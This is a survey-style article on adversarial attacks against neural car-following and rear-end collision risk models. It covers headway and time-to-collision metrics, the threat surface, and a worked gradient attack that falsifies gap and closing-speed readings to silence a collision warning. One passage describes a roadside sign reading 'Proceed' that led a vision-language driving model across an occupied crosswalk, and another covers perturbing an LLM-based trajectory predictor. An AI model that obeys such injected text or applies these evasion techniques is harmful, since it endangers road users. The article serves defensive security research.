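# Adversarial attacks on neural car-following and rear-end collision risk models: threat surface, known attacks and defences

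## What do neural car-following and rear-end risk models compute?

A car-following model describes how a vehicle adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead in its lane. Traffic engineers have written such models since the 1950s, mostly to simulate traffic, and carmakers now build simple versions into cars that keep their own distance (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, *Car-Following Models*, 2023). A rear-end risk model uses much the same information to estimate how dangerous the situation is, as a probability of collision or as a class such as "high risk". Rear-end collisions make up roughly 10 to 20% of crashes, according to *A Follow-Up Risk Identification Model Based on Multi-Source Information Fusion* (2025).

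Car-following and rear-end risk models used to be short formulas, but many are now neural networks, which are functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers can check a six-parameter formula by hand, but not a network this large. An attacker who feeds the network a false distance or tampers with its training examples may make its output badly wrong.

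### From sensor to brake

The lead vehicle is the car in front, and the follower is the car behind it, whose models the attack targets. Software finds and tracks the lead vehicle in raw data from the follower's camera, radar or lidar (a laser range-finder), and estimates its distance and speed. Other functions then act on these estimates.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed on an open road and keeps a chosen distance behind a lead vehicle. Forward collision warning alerts the driver when a collision seems near. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), a separate function, applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent, usually after the warning. ACC works continuously in normal driving, while AEB should almost never act. They also tend to measure closeness differently. ACC controls time headway, and systems that mitigate collisions often use time to collision (Puphal, Probst and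 Eggert, 2023, *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving*).

A neural network can be used at any step of this chain. Most commonly, a network performs the first step, finding vehicles in the camera image. Other networks may estimate distances from the image, choose the follower's acceleration or output the risk. Some designs use a single network to go from video to risk without computing an explicit distance. *Vision-Based Collision Warning Systems with Deep Learning* (Chitraranjan, Vipulananthan and Sritharan, 2025) notes that manufacturers usually keep their warning and braking algorithms proprietary, so it is hard to know how closely production cars resemble the published designs.

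### Gap, headway and time to collision

The gap, s, is the distance in metres from the follower's front bumper to the lead vehicle's rear bumper. The closing speed, Δv, is the follower's speed v minus the lead vehicle's speed, so it is positive while the gap shrinks (some papers use the opposite sign). Time headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, s/v. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, s/Δv, and is defined only while the gap is shrinking.

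A follower travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 36 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at 27 m/s, has a headway of 36/30 = 1.2 seconds. The closing speed is 3 m/s, so the TTC is 36/3 = 12 seconds. The follower is tailgating by the headway measure, even though its TTC leaves it time to spare.

The numbers differ because they rest on different assumptions about the lead vehicle. TTC is the time to impact if both cars hold their present speeds. Headway is the time the follower needs to reach the spot where the lead vehicle's rear bumper is now, which would be the time to impact if the lead vehicle stopped dead. Headway therefore does not depend on the lead vehicle's speed. If the lead vehicle speeds up to 30 m/s, the headway is still 1.2 seconds, but there is no longer a finite TTC. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) sets TTC to infinity in that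 case, while *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* (Dikilitaş and Sayar, 2026) leaves it undefined unless the follower is faster by more than 0.1 m/s.

Headway and TTC disagree in the opposite way at the tail of a traffic jam. A follower travelling at 30 m/s, 80 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, has a headway of 2.7 seconds, which is acceptable by most rules of thumb, but a TTC of only 4 seconds.

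Comparing headway thresholds across papers first requires checking how each paper defines headway, including which points on the two vehicles it measures between. More than half of the articles covered by *A systematic review on close-following or short headways* (2019) did not define this clearly. Dikilitaş and Sayar measure from the front of one vehicle to the front of the other, because a single roadside camera cannot reliably measure the length of the lead vehicle. If that vehicle is 4.5 m long, the 36 m gap becomes a front-to-front distance of 40.5 m, and the headway becomes 1.35 seconds.

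### Does headway measure risk at all?

Traffic law mostly assumes that it does. A common rule sets the minimum distance in metres at half the speed in km/h, which Dikilitaş and Sayar show is the same as a 1.8-second headway when both vehicles travel at the same speed. At 108 km/h the rule requires 54 m, so the follower in the example breaks it by a wide margin.

Some of the evidence for the assumption is weaker than it looks. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, reports that police register short headway as the cause of 80% of rear-end collisions. But police record the cause after the crash, when the follower was by definition too close at some moment, and in-depth investigations have found that inattention is a more common cause than tailgating. Comparisons between drivers provide better evidence. Kong (2022) cites work in which the share of time a driver spent at very short headways,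 for instance under 0.4 seconds, identified aggressive drivers who were also involved in more crashes and near-crashes. This links headway to the driver but doesn't show whether any particular second at a short headway was dangerous.

Mamdoohi, Zavareh and colleagues compared TTC with headway and found that in almost all the conflicts TTC identified, headway was also below its critical threshold, but a considerable number of events that were risky by headway were safe by TTC. This may mean that headway raises many false alarms. Dikilitaş and Sayar, drawing on earlier work by Vogel, instead interpret a short headway as a potential danger and a small TTC as a conflict already under way.

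Puphal and colleagues write that headway and TTC "lack theoretical derivations" and fit only special situations, such as one car following another. Their alternative represents each car's future position as a probability distribution and adds up the chance of overlap over the coming seconds. In their tests it detected crashes at least 1.1 seconds ahead, compared with 0.7 seconds for TTC, and produced far fewer false detections than TTC or a simpler probabilistic method. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* cautions more mildly that measures computed from the cars' present motion grade the severity of a conflict under stated assumptions and do not directly estimate crash probability.

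That caution seems right, though headway still has a limited use. A driver can hold a one-second headway for an hour without incident, so headway is a poor predictor of the next few seconds. It does indicate how dangerous it would be if the lead vehicle braked, because at equal speeds it limits how long the follower can safely wait before braking. Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, conclude from earlier studies that no single safe headway applies across speeds, visibility conditions and road types.

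### The Intelligent Driver Model

The usual reference among car-following models is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It outputs the follower's acceleration:

acceleration = a · [ 1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)² ]

s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

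Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, a is the maximum acceleration, b is a comfortable braking rate, T is the desired headway, s₀ is the gap in standing traffic, s* is the desired gap, and δ is an exponent, usually 4. The term with v₀ reduces the acceleration toward zero as the car nears that speed. The term with s* produces braking that grows with the square of the ratio of the desired gap to the actual one.

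In *SEIDM*, Yao and Luo (2026) call the model a cornerstone of ACC and use a = 1.46 m/s², b = 2.0 m/s², T = 1.6 seconds and s₀ = 2 m. With these values and a desired speed of 120 km/h, the desired gap in the example is 2 + 48 + 26.3 = 76.3 m, more than twice the actual 36 m, and the formula gives very hard braking of about 6.1 m/s². If the lead vehicle is also travelling at 30 m/s, the closing speed falls from 3 m/s to zero and the last term of s* vanishes, which reduces the desired gap to 50 m and the braking to 2.3 m/s².

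Treiber and colleagues included closing speed (Δv) in the formula because an earlier model that used only the gap (s) and the follower's own speed (v) avoided crashes only if cars adapted their speed within about 0.9 seconds, which requires unrealistic accelerations. With closing speed included, a follower that needs more than comfortable braking to avoid a standing obstacle brakes harder than strictly necessary, which brings the situation back under control. This makes the model collision-free in simulation, but that property depends on accurate values of s, v and Δv, which the formula does not check.

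Yao and Luo think the model brakes too readily. Their modified version multiplies the braking term by a factor that depends on the larger of two ratios, 1.6 seconds over the headway and 2.7 seconds over the TTC, or on a blend of the two when they are close. A factor above 1 means danger. In the example the ratios are 1.33 and 0.23, so the follower is in danger because of its headway alone. Yao and Luo added headway for this situation, where both cars travel fast at nearly the same speed and the TTC stays large while the gap shrinks.

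### Networks that follow

A neural car-following model usually keeps the inputs and the output of the Intelligent Driver Model and replaces the formula in the middle.

The most direct way to obtain a neural car-following model is to fit it to recorded driving. The recordings contain thousands of moments with a gap, a speed, a closing speed and what the driver did next, and training adjusts the network until its output is close to the driver's response. Drivers react late and anticipate, so the last few seconds matter as well as the present instant. Recurrent networks suit this because they process measurements one time step at a time and carry an internal state forward. In one common type, the gated recurrent unit, learned "gates" control how much of the old state is kept at each step and how much the new measurement replaces.

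Fitting to recordings in this way is also the simplest form of imitation learning, called behavioural cloning. Its weakness appears when the network controls the car. In an open-loop test, researchers score predictions on recorded data, so an error at one step does not affect the next input. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the car and so changes the next gap. Small errors can then carry the follower into situations that no human driver in the recordings encountered, where its output is largely a guess. To reduce this problem, some methods let the model drive in a simulator during training while a second network learns to distinguish its trajectories from human ones, and they train the model to make the two harder to distinguish.

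Reinforcement learning does not need examples of human driving. A designer writes a reward, a simulator supplies the traffic, and the training algorithm tries out accelerations and reinforces those that raise the total reward. For car following, the reward typically penalises a small TTC, a headway far from the desired one and abrupt changes in acceleration, so it uses the classical measures to define good driving. A controller trained in a simulator with exact measurements also gets no practice with false ones.

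Zhang and colleagues add a newer class to their survey, which they call knowledge-driven: car following with large generative models.

### Networks that judge risk

Crashes are rare, at about 0.1 to 5 per million kilometres on German roads according to Puphal and colleagues, so few datasets contain enough real collisions to train a neural risk model. Researchers therefore usually create the labels themselves, by computing headway or TTC for each moment of recorded driving and labelling the moments below a chosen threshold as risky.

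*A Follow-Up Risk Identification Model Based on Multi-Source Information Fusion* uses 3,222 stretches of car following from SHRP2, a large American study of people driving their own cars. Moments with a time to collision (TTC) that is negative or above 5 seconds are discarded as free of risk, and a clustering algorithm sorts the remaining TTC values into four levels of risk and one of no risk. A classifier then takes two seconds of data on the driver, vehicle, road and surroundings and predicts the class for the following two seconds. The best version correctly predicted whether there was a risk 91.33% of the time and the level of risk 70.14% of the time.

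Kalantari and colleagues labelled risk mainly by headway, using data from 39 Belgian drivers on 7,163 trips. They let the threshold change over time, arguing that a fixed one works poorly when the driver or the road changes. They trained a deep neural network and two methods based on decision trees. One of the tree methods performed consistently as the threshold changed. The neural network detected more of the risky moments at low thresholds, but its results varied more from run to run.

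A risk model can assess a whole traffic scene instead of a single follower. In *HIA-GAT*, Malazizi, Sartipi and colleagues (2026) label a frame of freeway traffic as risky if any pair of cars in it has a TTC below a threshold (0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds in different runs) or if a lane change meets a similar, separate criterion. Their network treats the cars as nodes of a graph and the relations between them as edges. Averaged over the threshold settings, it scored a randomly chosen risky frame above a randomly chosen safe one about 84% of the time on one freeway and 87% on the other. For rear-end risk, the graph often added little, and simpler models that pooled the cars' data could do as well.

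When the inputs include gap and speed, as they do in the freeway model, a network trained on these labels is largely learning to reproduce a division and a comparison that could be done directly. High accuracy then means good agreement with the chosen threshold and gives little information about crashes. The choice of threshold also matters a good deal. The table applies several published rules to the example above, which has a headway of 1.2 seconds and a TTC of 12 seconds.

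| Rule | Result for the example |
|---|---|
| Headway below 1.0 s (Dikilitaş and Sayar) | safe |
| Headway below 1.8 s (Dikilitaş and Sayar) | risky |
| Headway between 0.6 and 2.5 s (Kalantari and colleagues) | danger level, below "avoidable crash" |
| Larger of 1.6 s/headway and 2.7 s/TTC above 1 (Yao and Luo) | risky |
| TTC below 1.5 s (Malazizi and colleagues) | safe |
| TTC below 3 or 4 s (Dikilitaş and Sayar) | safe |

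Some designs don't use a fixed threshold on either measure. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning*, argue that fixed TTC rules fail because TTC leaves out acceleration and the state of the road. Their system uses a recurrent network to predict the paths of surrounding cars, combines the prediction with relative motion and road curvature into a risk score, and compares the score with a threshold that adapts to recent traffic. It still uses TTC, computed from the predicted paths. They report a false alarm rate of 8.2% and an average warning lead time of 2.8 seconds.

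### Networks that take video as input

Chitraranjan and colleagues reviewed 31 warning systems that use only cameras on the following vehicle and found two designs. Most are pipelines in which a network detects the vehicle ahead, a further step estimates its distance from its position in the image, and the system issues a warning when the distance, closing speed or time to collision crosses a threshold.

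Estimating distance from an image is the fragile step, since a single camera does not measure depth. Some systems assume a flat road and calculate distance from the camera's geometry, while others train a network to estimate depth at every pixel. A few use cruder rules. Elkholy and colleagues' system slows the car when the box around the detected vehicle fills 40 to 60% of the image width, and brakes fully above 60%. Because a motorcycle is narrow, it can be dangerously close without triggering either response.

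The other design uses a network that takes video and outputs the probability of a future collision without estimating distance. It needs many recordings of real accidents for training, whereas the pipeline needs them only for testing. It also gives engineers no estimated gap to compare with a radar reading. The review found that most systems in both groups were inadequately tested, and the published evidence for two of the pipelines was a handful of images. Good results for a camera-based risk model on undisturbed footage are therefore an unreliable baseline for measuring the effect of an attack.

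### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input to which somebody has deliberately made a small change so that a model gives a wrong output. The usual formal version starts with an input x and looks for a change d, within a fixed size limit, that makes the output for x + d wrong. For a car-following model, the input might be a gap reading, a radar return or a camera image with a few altered patches. A small change can flip the answer of any rule with a threshold if the input lies right beside the threshold. In a neural network, a well-chosen small change can also produce a large error far from any boundary that a human would recognise, even if the network performs well on ordinary data and on random noise. An attacker with white-box access knows the network's internals and can calculate which way to push each input (a gradient attack). With black-box access, the attacker sees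 only outputs or behaviour and has to probe the model, or build a substitute network and hope that inputs that fool the substitute also fool the original. An evasion attack changes the inputs of a finished model while it is in use, so the harm normally ends when the false inputs stop. A poisoning attack changes the training data, so the resulting model is wrong from the start, perhaps only in situations that the attacker has picked.

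## Where can an attacker reach these models, and to what end?

An attacker rarely needs direct access to a car-following model. The model acts on a gap, a speed and a closing speed, and a false value introduced anywhere before these inputs reach it can affect braking. An attacker could alter the scene in front of the car or interfere with its sensors, its internal network or, in some designs, radio messages from other vehicles. The manufacturer's remote software updates and the data used to train the model are also possible points of attack.

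Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, sort attacks on vehicle vision systems by whether the attacker changes the inputs, the model or the data. They also distinguish physical, remote and privileged access. With physical access, an attacker can place objects near the road or interfere with exposed sensors. With remote access, the attacker can send false signals or messages. With privileged access, which an employee or a successful intruder might have, the attacker can change stored data, software or model parameters.

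### The scene and the sensors

An attacker can change the scene without electronics or contact with the target car. A printed pattern on the back of a vehicle may mislead the camera of the car behind. Gupta and Passerone rate the skill needed to exploit a camera as low, a lidar as medium and a radar as medium to high. They conclude that inputs are the most exposed part of the system in practice, because patches, printed signs and light sources are cheap and an attacker can reuse them elsewhere.

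An attacker can send false radio signals to a vehicle's radar sensor to make a phantom obstacle appear, hide a real vehicle or change its apparent speed, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception of autonomous vehicles. These effects correspond closely to changes in the gap and closing speed that a car-following model takes as input.

Of those 48 studies, 41 tamper with the input. Most tested their attacks on recorded datasets or in simulation, and some tried them physically. The review lists no car-following or rear-end risk models among its targets. The closest are networks that detect and track vehicles and networks that estimate depth from a single camera. The evidence for this part of the chain therefore mostly concerns the stage before the models discussed here.

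*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that physical tests tend to involve one vehicle on one specially built course, so it is hard to know whether the attack would work on another car. Sensors vary widely between cars. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. A false image could determine the gap estimate in a camera-only car but be contradicted by lidar in the Waymo.

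An attacker can also reach some models through words in the scene. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) describes experiments at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on driving models that process both images and language. In one, a sign reading "Proceed" led a model called DriveLM to drive through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The sign worked in yellow on a darker green but not in black on neon green. The team used simulations and a miniature car, and Ismail does not consider the attack a danger to existing vehicles yet. The attack would matter for the newest kind of car-following model, which is built on large generative models.

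### The in-vehicle network

An estimate of the gap still has to travel to the computer that acts on it, and for decades many cars have carried such messages on a controller area network (CAN), which connects the onboard computers for sensors, brakes, steering and entertainment. In September 2026 Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reported seven previously unknown flaws in CAN XL, the latest version of the standard. CAN XL's core rules for sending messages and handling errors also retain every known weakness of the older versions. The researchers expect it to become the main network for driver assistance.

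An attacker who controls one computer on the network could replace another computer's messages, take a chosen computer offline or send different information to different systems. Replacing a message that contains the measured gap is a form of false data injection, in which the attacker swaps or offsets a measurement before the model reads it. Sending different information to different systems could be harder to detect, because a monitoring computer might receive the true gap while the cruise control receives a false one.

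The team confirmed the flaws in commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test bench that mimics a vehicle network. Every attack requires the intruder to already control a connected computer, so the work gives no way of breaking into a car. Few production vehicles use CAN XL yet, so there is still time to change the standard. The researchers propose new rules, message authentication and systems that detect unusual activity.

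*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) describes industry practice against older attacks, including false CAN messages, as "relatively mature". That looks optimistic for CAN XL, where several attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on classic CAN.

An intruder this deep in the car may not need to fool a model. A 2015 experiment on a Jeep Cherokee showed that a break-in through the entertainment system could give control of the steering, throttle and brakes (CHIP, *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie*, 2026). Falsifying the gap has one advantage over commanding the brakes directly, because the braking command then comes from the proper computer and looks legitimate.

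### Messages, software and training data

Ordinary ACC measures the gap with the car's own sensors. Cooperative designs also use the position and speed that the vehicle ahead broadcasts by radio, so a false broadcast can reach every nearby car that trusts it. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, modelled six attacks on ACC as changes to the inputs of a car-following formula and simulated them. They caution that these mathematical scenarios may not directly represent real cyberattacks.

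Attackers can reach the most cars through software. A Swedish analysis of 413 vehicle-software flaws from 2022 to 2024, reported by CHIP, found that the share of flaws in mobile apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled compared with a decade earlier. Competing manufacturers also install the same chips, so one supplier's mistake can expose hundreds of thousands of cars. *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* (Paganini, 2026) describes a recent remote hack that gave control of the car's lights, audio and cabin surveillance.

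A supplier could attack through a normal over-the-air update without breaking in. *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), an EU-wide assessment by the NIS Cooperation Group, identified 107 risks and ranked 14 as top risks. In one of the top scenarios, a government or military pressures a supplier into hiding a malicious change in such an update. The update would arrive by an authorised route and bypass many of the controls that EU vehicle approval requires.

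Malicious software could also alter the models' inputs without changing the models themselves. An early example is *RoboTack*, which *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) tested in simulation. It briefly changed the apparent paths of other road users. The attack succeeded in 84.1% of runs with pedestrians and 31.7% of runs with vehicles, so a lead vehicle was harder to falsify than a pedestrian.

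Tampering with training data differs from all of these because it happens long before the drive. Khan and colleagues classify only three of their 48 studies as data poisoning.

| Where the attacker acts | Access needed | What changes in the model's input | Vehicles one attack reaches | Where researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Physical, near the road | Camera image, and so the estimated gap and closing speed | The car behind a marked vehicle, or every vulnerable car that passes a fixed object | Mostly recorded data and simulation, some physical tests (Khan and colleagues) |
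| Sensors | Remote signal, within range | Radar or lidar return, and so the gap and closing speed | Usually the car within range of the signal | Mostly recorded data and simulation, some physical tests (Khan and colleagues) |
| In-vehicle network | Control of one onboard computer | Any value sent over the network | One car per break-in | Test bench (Georgia Tech) |
| Messages from other vehicles | Ability to send or alter messages that the car trusts | Reported position and speed of the vehicle ahead | Every car in range that uses the messages | Simulation (Li and colleagues) |
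| Software and updates | Privileged: a supplier, an insider or an intruder | Any input, or the model itself | Up to a whole fleet | Takeover of a real car's controls (CHIP); false paths of other vehicles in simulation only (*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*) |
| Training data | Ability to add to or alter the dataset | The learned parameters, and sometimes a trigger in later inputs | Every car that runs the trained model | Mostly recorded data, for other perception tasks (Khan and colleagues) |

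### Hiding a danger, inventing one, or disturbing traffic

According to an earlier review, also titled *SoK* (2022), most attackers in the research literature aim to cause a safety hazard, and a few aim only to impair the vehicle's mobility. A following vehicle can create a hazard by braking too late or by braking without cause.

An attacker can make the follower brake late by hiding the lead vehicle or making it seem farther away or faster than it is. Li and colleagues' "blinding attack" does this by giving the model the distance (up to a cap) and speed of a car farther up the road. In the earlier example (30 m/s, 36 m behind a lead vehicle at 27 m/s), the Intelligent Driver Model brakes at about 6.1 m/s². If it instead receives the values for a car 100 m away travelling at 30 m/s, it accelerates at about 0.1 m/s². The follower would then hit the real lead vehicle in less than 12 seconds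 unless the driver or AEB intervened.

An attacker can make the follower brake for nothing by faking a lead vehicle. A follower on an empty road that received the 36 m and 27 m/s from the example would brake at the same 6.1 m/s². This endangers the vehicle behind, whose driver sees no reason to slow down. A fake vehicle may need to last only long enough to trigger the braking, whereas a real vehicle has to stay hidden while the gap closes. In the *RoboTack* simulations, causing an accident with another vehicle took 48 consecutive camera frames.

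Smaller errors can be enough for an attacker who wants congestion or higher fuel use. Each time the follower brakes and speeds up again without cause, the car behind has to react as well. Li and colleagues simulated this on a closed loop of road, varying how many cars used ACC and which ones the attacker had compromised. They mainly measured variation in speed and spacing. Electric cars varied less in both than combustion cars and recovered faster after the attack. Fuel use presumably rises with this variation, but these measures don't show by how much.

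### Rating a threat under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, includes a method for ranking threats called threat analysis and risk assessment. It combines how much harm an attack could do (impact) with how easily somebody could carry it out (feasibility). *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies this method to camera-based perception networks in highly automated cars.

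The risk assessment starts by defining the system and listing its assets, the things that need protection. One asset is the network's output, the list of objects it passes to the planning software. The assessment then identifies which property of the asset matters, here its integrity, and describes a scenario in which an attacker violates it. In one scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network classify the vehicle as empty road. The assessment rates the impact as high, because a crash could follow, and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker needs to get physically close. Together these give a high risk, which it recommends reducing through adversarial training and better robustness to physical changes.

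Rapid scene changes that slow the network down have medium impact and feasibility, which gives a medium risk. A delay in passing the output to the planning software also has medium impact but low feasibility, so the risk is low and the paper recommends accepting it with monitoring.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are based on their own judgement, not incident data. They rate the feasibility of poisoning the training data as high because injection is easy, while Gupta and Passerone say that poisoning generally requires privileged access. The disagreement is probably about where the data come from. Pavlitska and colleagues imagine an attacker who uploads manipulated images, which is easy if outsiders can contribute to the dataset. A carmaker that trains only on recordings from its own test cars is much harder to poison.

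The ratings also do not account for the number of vehicles an attack could affect. The sticker and the poisoned dataset are both rated high risk, although the sticker threatens the cars behind one vehicle and the dataset could affect a whole fleet. The sticker's rating does not transfer directly to a car with ordinary ACC, because the driver is supposed to be watching the road and an attentive driver lowers the impact. However, the driver's attention is also a vulnerability. Researchers at Western University have begun a project on attackers who exploit drivers' reactions, for instance by using knowledge of how long people take to regain control. They argue that current cybersecurity frameworks do not adequately cover this.

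### Has it happened on a public road?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a malicious attack on a public road against a car-following model, a rear-end risk model or the perception that feeds them. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) reports that people usually assume real-world failures of vision systems are benign, and that conventional security flaws seem to be more common in practice than attacks on the AI itself.

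The absence of known cases is limited evidence that attacks have not happened. A crash caused by a misleading pattern would look much like an ordinary perception failure unless investigators recovered the pattern, and outsiders often cannot see the relevant data. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in the United States that involved Teslas standing still in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. Nothing in the report points to an attack, but the crashes show how dangerous an unexpected stop can be.

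Researchers who test attacks on real cars also have good reason to stay off public roads. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested attacks on a car's mapping of the road, with special permission, on closed roads in an industrial park. One person operated the car, another watched for pedestrians and held a remote emergency brake, and a third handled the attack equipment.

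## How small a change in reported speed or distance misleads a model?

An attacker who can alter a gap or speed reading still has to choose the false value. Large errors are easy to notice, and an error in the wrong direction only makes the follower more cautious. Researchers therefore treat the choice as an optimisation problem, searching within certain limits for the false readings that shift the model's output most.

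In the notation already used for adversarial examples, x is now the true readings (s, v and Δv) and d the attacker's change to them. An attacker who wants a rear-end risk model f to underestimate a danger faces this problem:

maximise f(x) − f(x + d)

subject to |d_s| ≤ ε_s, |d_v| ≤ ε_v, |d_Δv| ≤ ε_Δv, and x + d physically consistent

Each ε is the largest error the attacker allows in one reading. If the model sounds an alarm above a threshold, the attacker can instead look for the smallest d that prevents the alarm.

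The size limits usually imitate sensor error. For example, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) keeps its false distance within the noise that the car's Kalman filter allows for, so that the filter does not correct it. A Kalman filter merges successive noisy measurements into one running estimate. Physical consistency means that the false readings must agree with each other and with how cars move. If the reported closing speed is 2 m/s, the reported gap must shrink by 2 m every second.

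### A worked example

In the earlier example, the follower travels at 30 m/s, 36 m behind a lead vehicle travelling at 27 m/s. The attacker changes the reported gap to 37.8 m, an error of 5%, and the reported closing speed from 3 to 2 m/s, an error of a third, but leaves the follower's own speed unchanged. The false closing speed only requires the lead vehicle to appear to travel at 28 m/s, an error of less than 4%. Closing speed is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either of them changes it a lot.

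An invented risk model shows the effect. It computes a score and then a risk between 0 and 1:

score = 4 · (1.5 − headway) + 20/TTC − 2.2

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

The second line is the logistic function, which gives 0.5 when the score is zero. Suppose the car warns the driver when the risk exceeds 0.5.

| | True readings | False readings |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 36 m | 37.8 m |
| Closing speed | 3 m/s | 2 m/s |
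| Time headway | 1.20 s | 1.26 s |
| Time to collision | 12 s | 18.9 s |
| Risk from the invented model | 0.66 (alarm) | 0.45 (no alarm) |
| Braking by the Intelligent Driver Model | 5.1 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |

In the last row, the false readings reduce the model's braking by more than a third. The model brakes at 5.1 m/s² on the true readings, rather than the 6.1 m/s² given earlier, because this row uses gentler settings than Yao and Luo's: a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s², a desired speed of 33 m/s, a desired headway of 1.5 seconds, a standing gap of 2 m and an exponent of 4.

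The alarm stays silent only because the true risk was fairly close to the threshold. If the true closing speed were 6 m/s, the same two errors would lower the risk from 0.91 to 0.80, and the driver would still get a warning. The braking has no threshold, so the errors weaken it in both situations.

The two false readings also have to agree with each other. If the attacker understates the closing speed by 1 m/s, the reported gap should exceed the true gap by another 1 m every second. An error of 1.8 m therefore fits a deception that began 1.8 seconds ago. The true gap was then 41.4 m (36 + 3 × 1.8), and a car closing at 2 m/s from there would now be 37.8 m away (41.4 − 2 × 1.8).

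This agreement is hard to maintain. After ten seconds of the same false closing speed, the gap error has to reach 10 m, which a second sensor could easily reveal. A sudden jump of 1 m/s at the start is also a problem for the attacker, because the lead vehicle seems to gain speed instantly. If the attacker instead phases in the speed error evenly over 3.6 seconds, the gap error reaches the same 1.8 m, and the lead vehicle seems to accelerate at only 0.3 m/s².

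### Following the gradient

This formula is short enough that anyone can see which way to push each reading. A neural network is too complicated for that, so a white-box attacker calculates its gradient, which lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each input. For the invented score, the gradient is about −0.18 per metre of gap and +0.56 per m/s of closing speed, so the attacker lowers the score by raising the reported gap and lowering the reported closing speed.

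The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only these plus and minus signs. It moves every input by its full limit in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

L is the model's error, which the attacker wants to increase, and ∇L is its gradient. In the example, one such step with limits of 1.8 m and 1 m/s gives the false readings in the table. The score falls by 0.85, close to the 0.88 estimated from the gradient. A smaller step would be enough for the attacker, since changes of about 1.4 m and 0.8 m/s bring the risk down to 0.5.

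A network's output can curve much more sharply than this score, so one large step may miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and moving the result back within the limits if it leaves them.

Random noise of the same size is much less effective than either method. Errors of 1.8 m in the gap and 1 m/s in the closing speed can combine in four ways, and only one (gap too long, closing speed too low) silences the invented alarm. With more inputs, random errors are even less likely to all push the output the same way. If a roughly linear model had 97 equally influential inputs, errors with well-chosen signs would move its output about ten times as far as typical random errors.

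In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked three driving models that take 97 numbers as input. These describe the car's own motion, its place in the lane, and the position, speed, size and type of up to ten nearby road users. From them, the models predict the car's path over the next 20 time steps. All three learned from recorded human driving, two by plain behavioural cloning and one by training against a second network. The team ran the models on live data from an Audi Q8 at three intersections, without letting them steer the car.

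On unaltered data, the models' final predicted positions were off by less than 0.1 m. FGSM, limited to changing each input by at most 0.05, raised this error to between 1.9 and 3.0 m. PGD, with the same limit and ten steps, raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 m. None of the three models was consistently more robust than the others.

The limit of 0.05 applies to the raw numbers whatever their unit. It allows a 5 cm change in distance, but it also allows a change in lane curvature of 0.05 per metre, which turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 m. Mohan and colleagues did not attack groups of inputs separately, so nobody knows how much of the 8 m came from false distances and speeds. The result shows that models with nearly perfect scores on clean data can fail badly under attack, but it gives no reliable figure for how wrong a gap reading has to be to cause such a failure.

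### Searching without the gradient

Much of the work on black-box attacks targets trajectory predictors, which forecast where a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. These predictors take similar inputs to car-following models, and some warning systems depend on them. For example, Hu and colleagues' collision warning system computes TTC from predicted paths.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, attacked a trajectory predictor built on Meta's language model Llama2-13B. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 samples from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The model takes a written description of the scene, including the speeds and distances of the surrounding vehicles, and predicts the car's path over the next four seconds and whether the car will keep its lane.

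The attacker may change one number about one surrounding vehicle, by at most 10%. The attack leaves the car's own data unchanged because they come from internal sensors that are harder for outsiders to reach. It uses a search method called differential evolution to choose which number to change and by how much. Here the method keeps a set of five candidate changes, combines them into new candidates, and keeps a new one only if it makes the prediction worse. The search runs for at most ten rounds.

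On 1,000 test samples, the average position error at four seconds rose from 0.70 to 0.90 m. The F1 score for lane-change predictions, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false detections, fell from 92 to 81. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect (0.66 m and 91).

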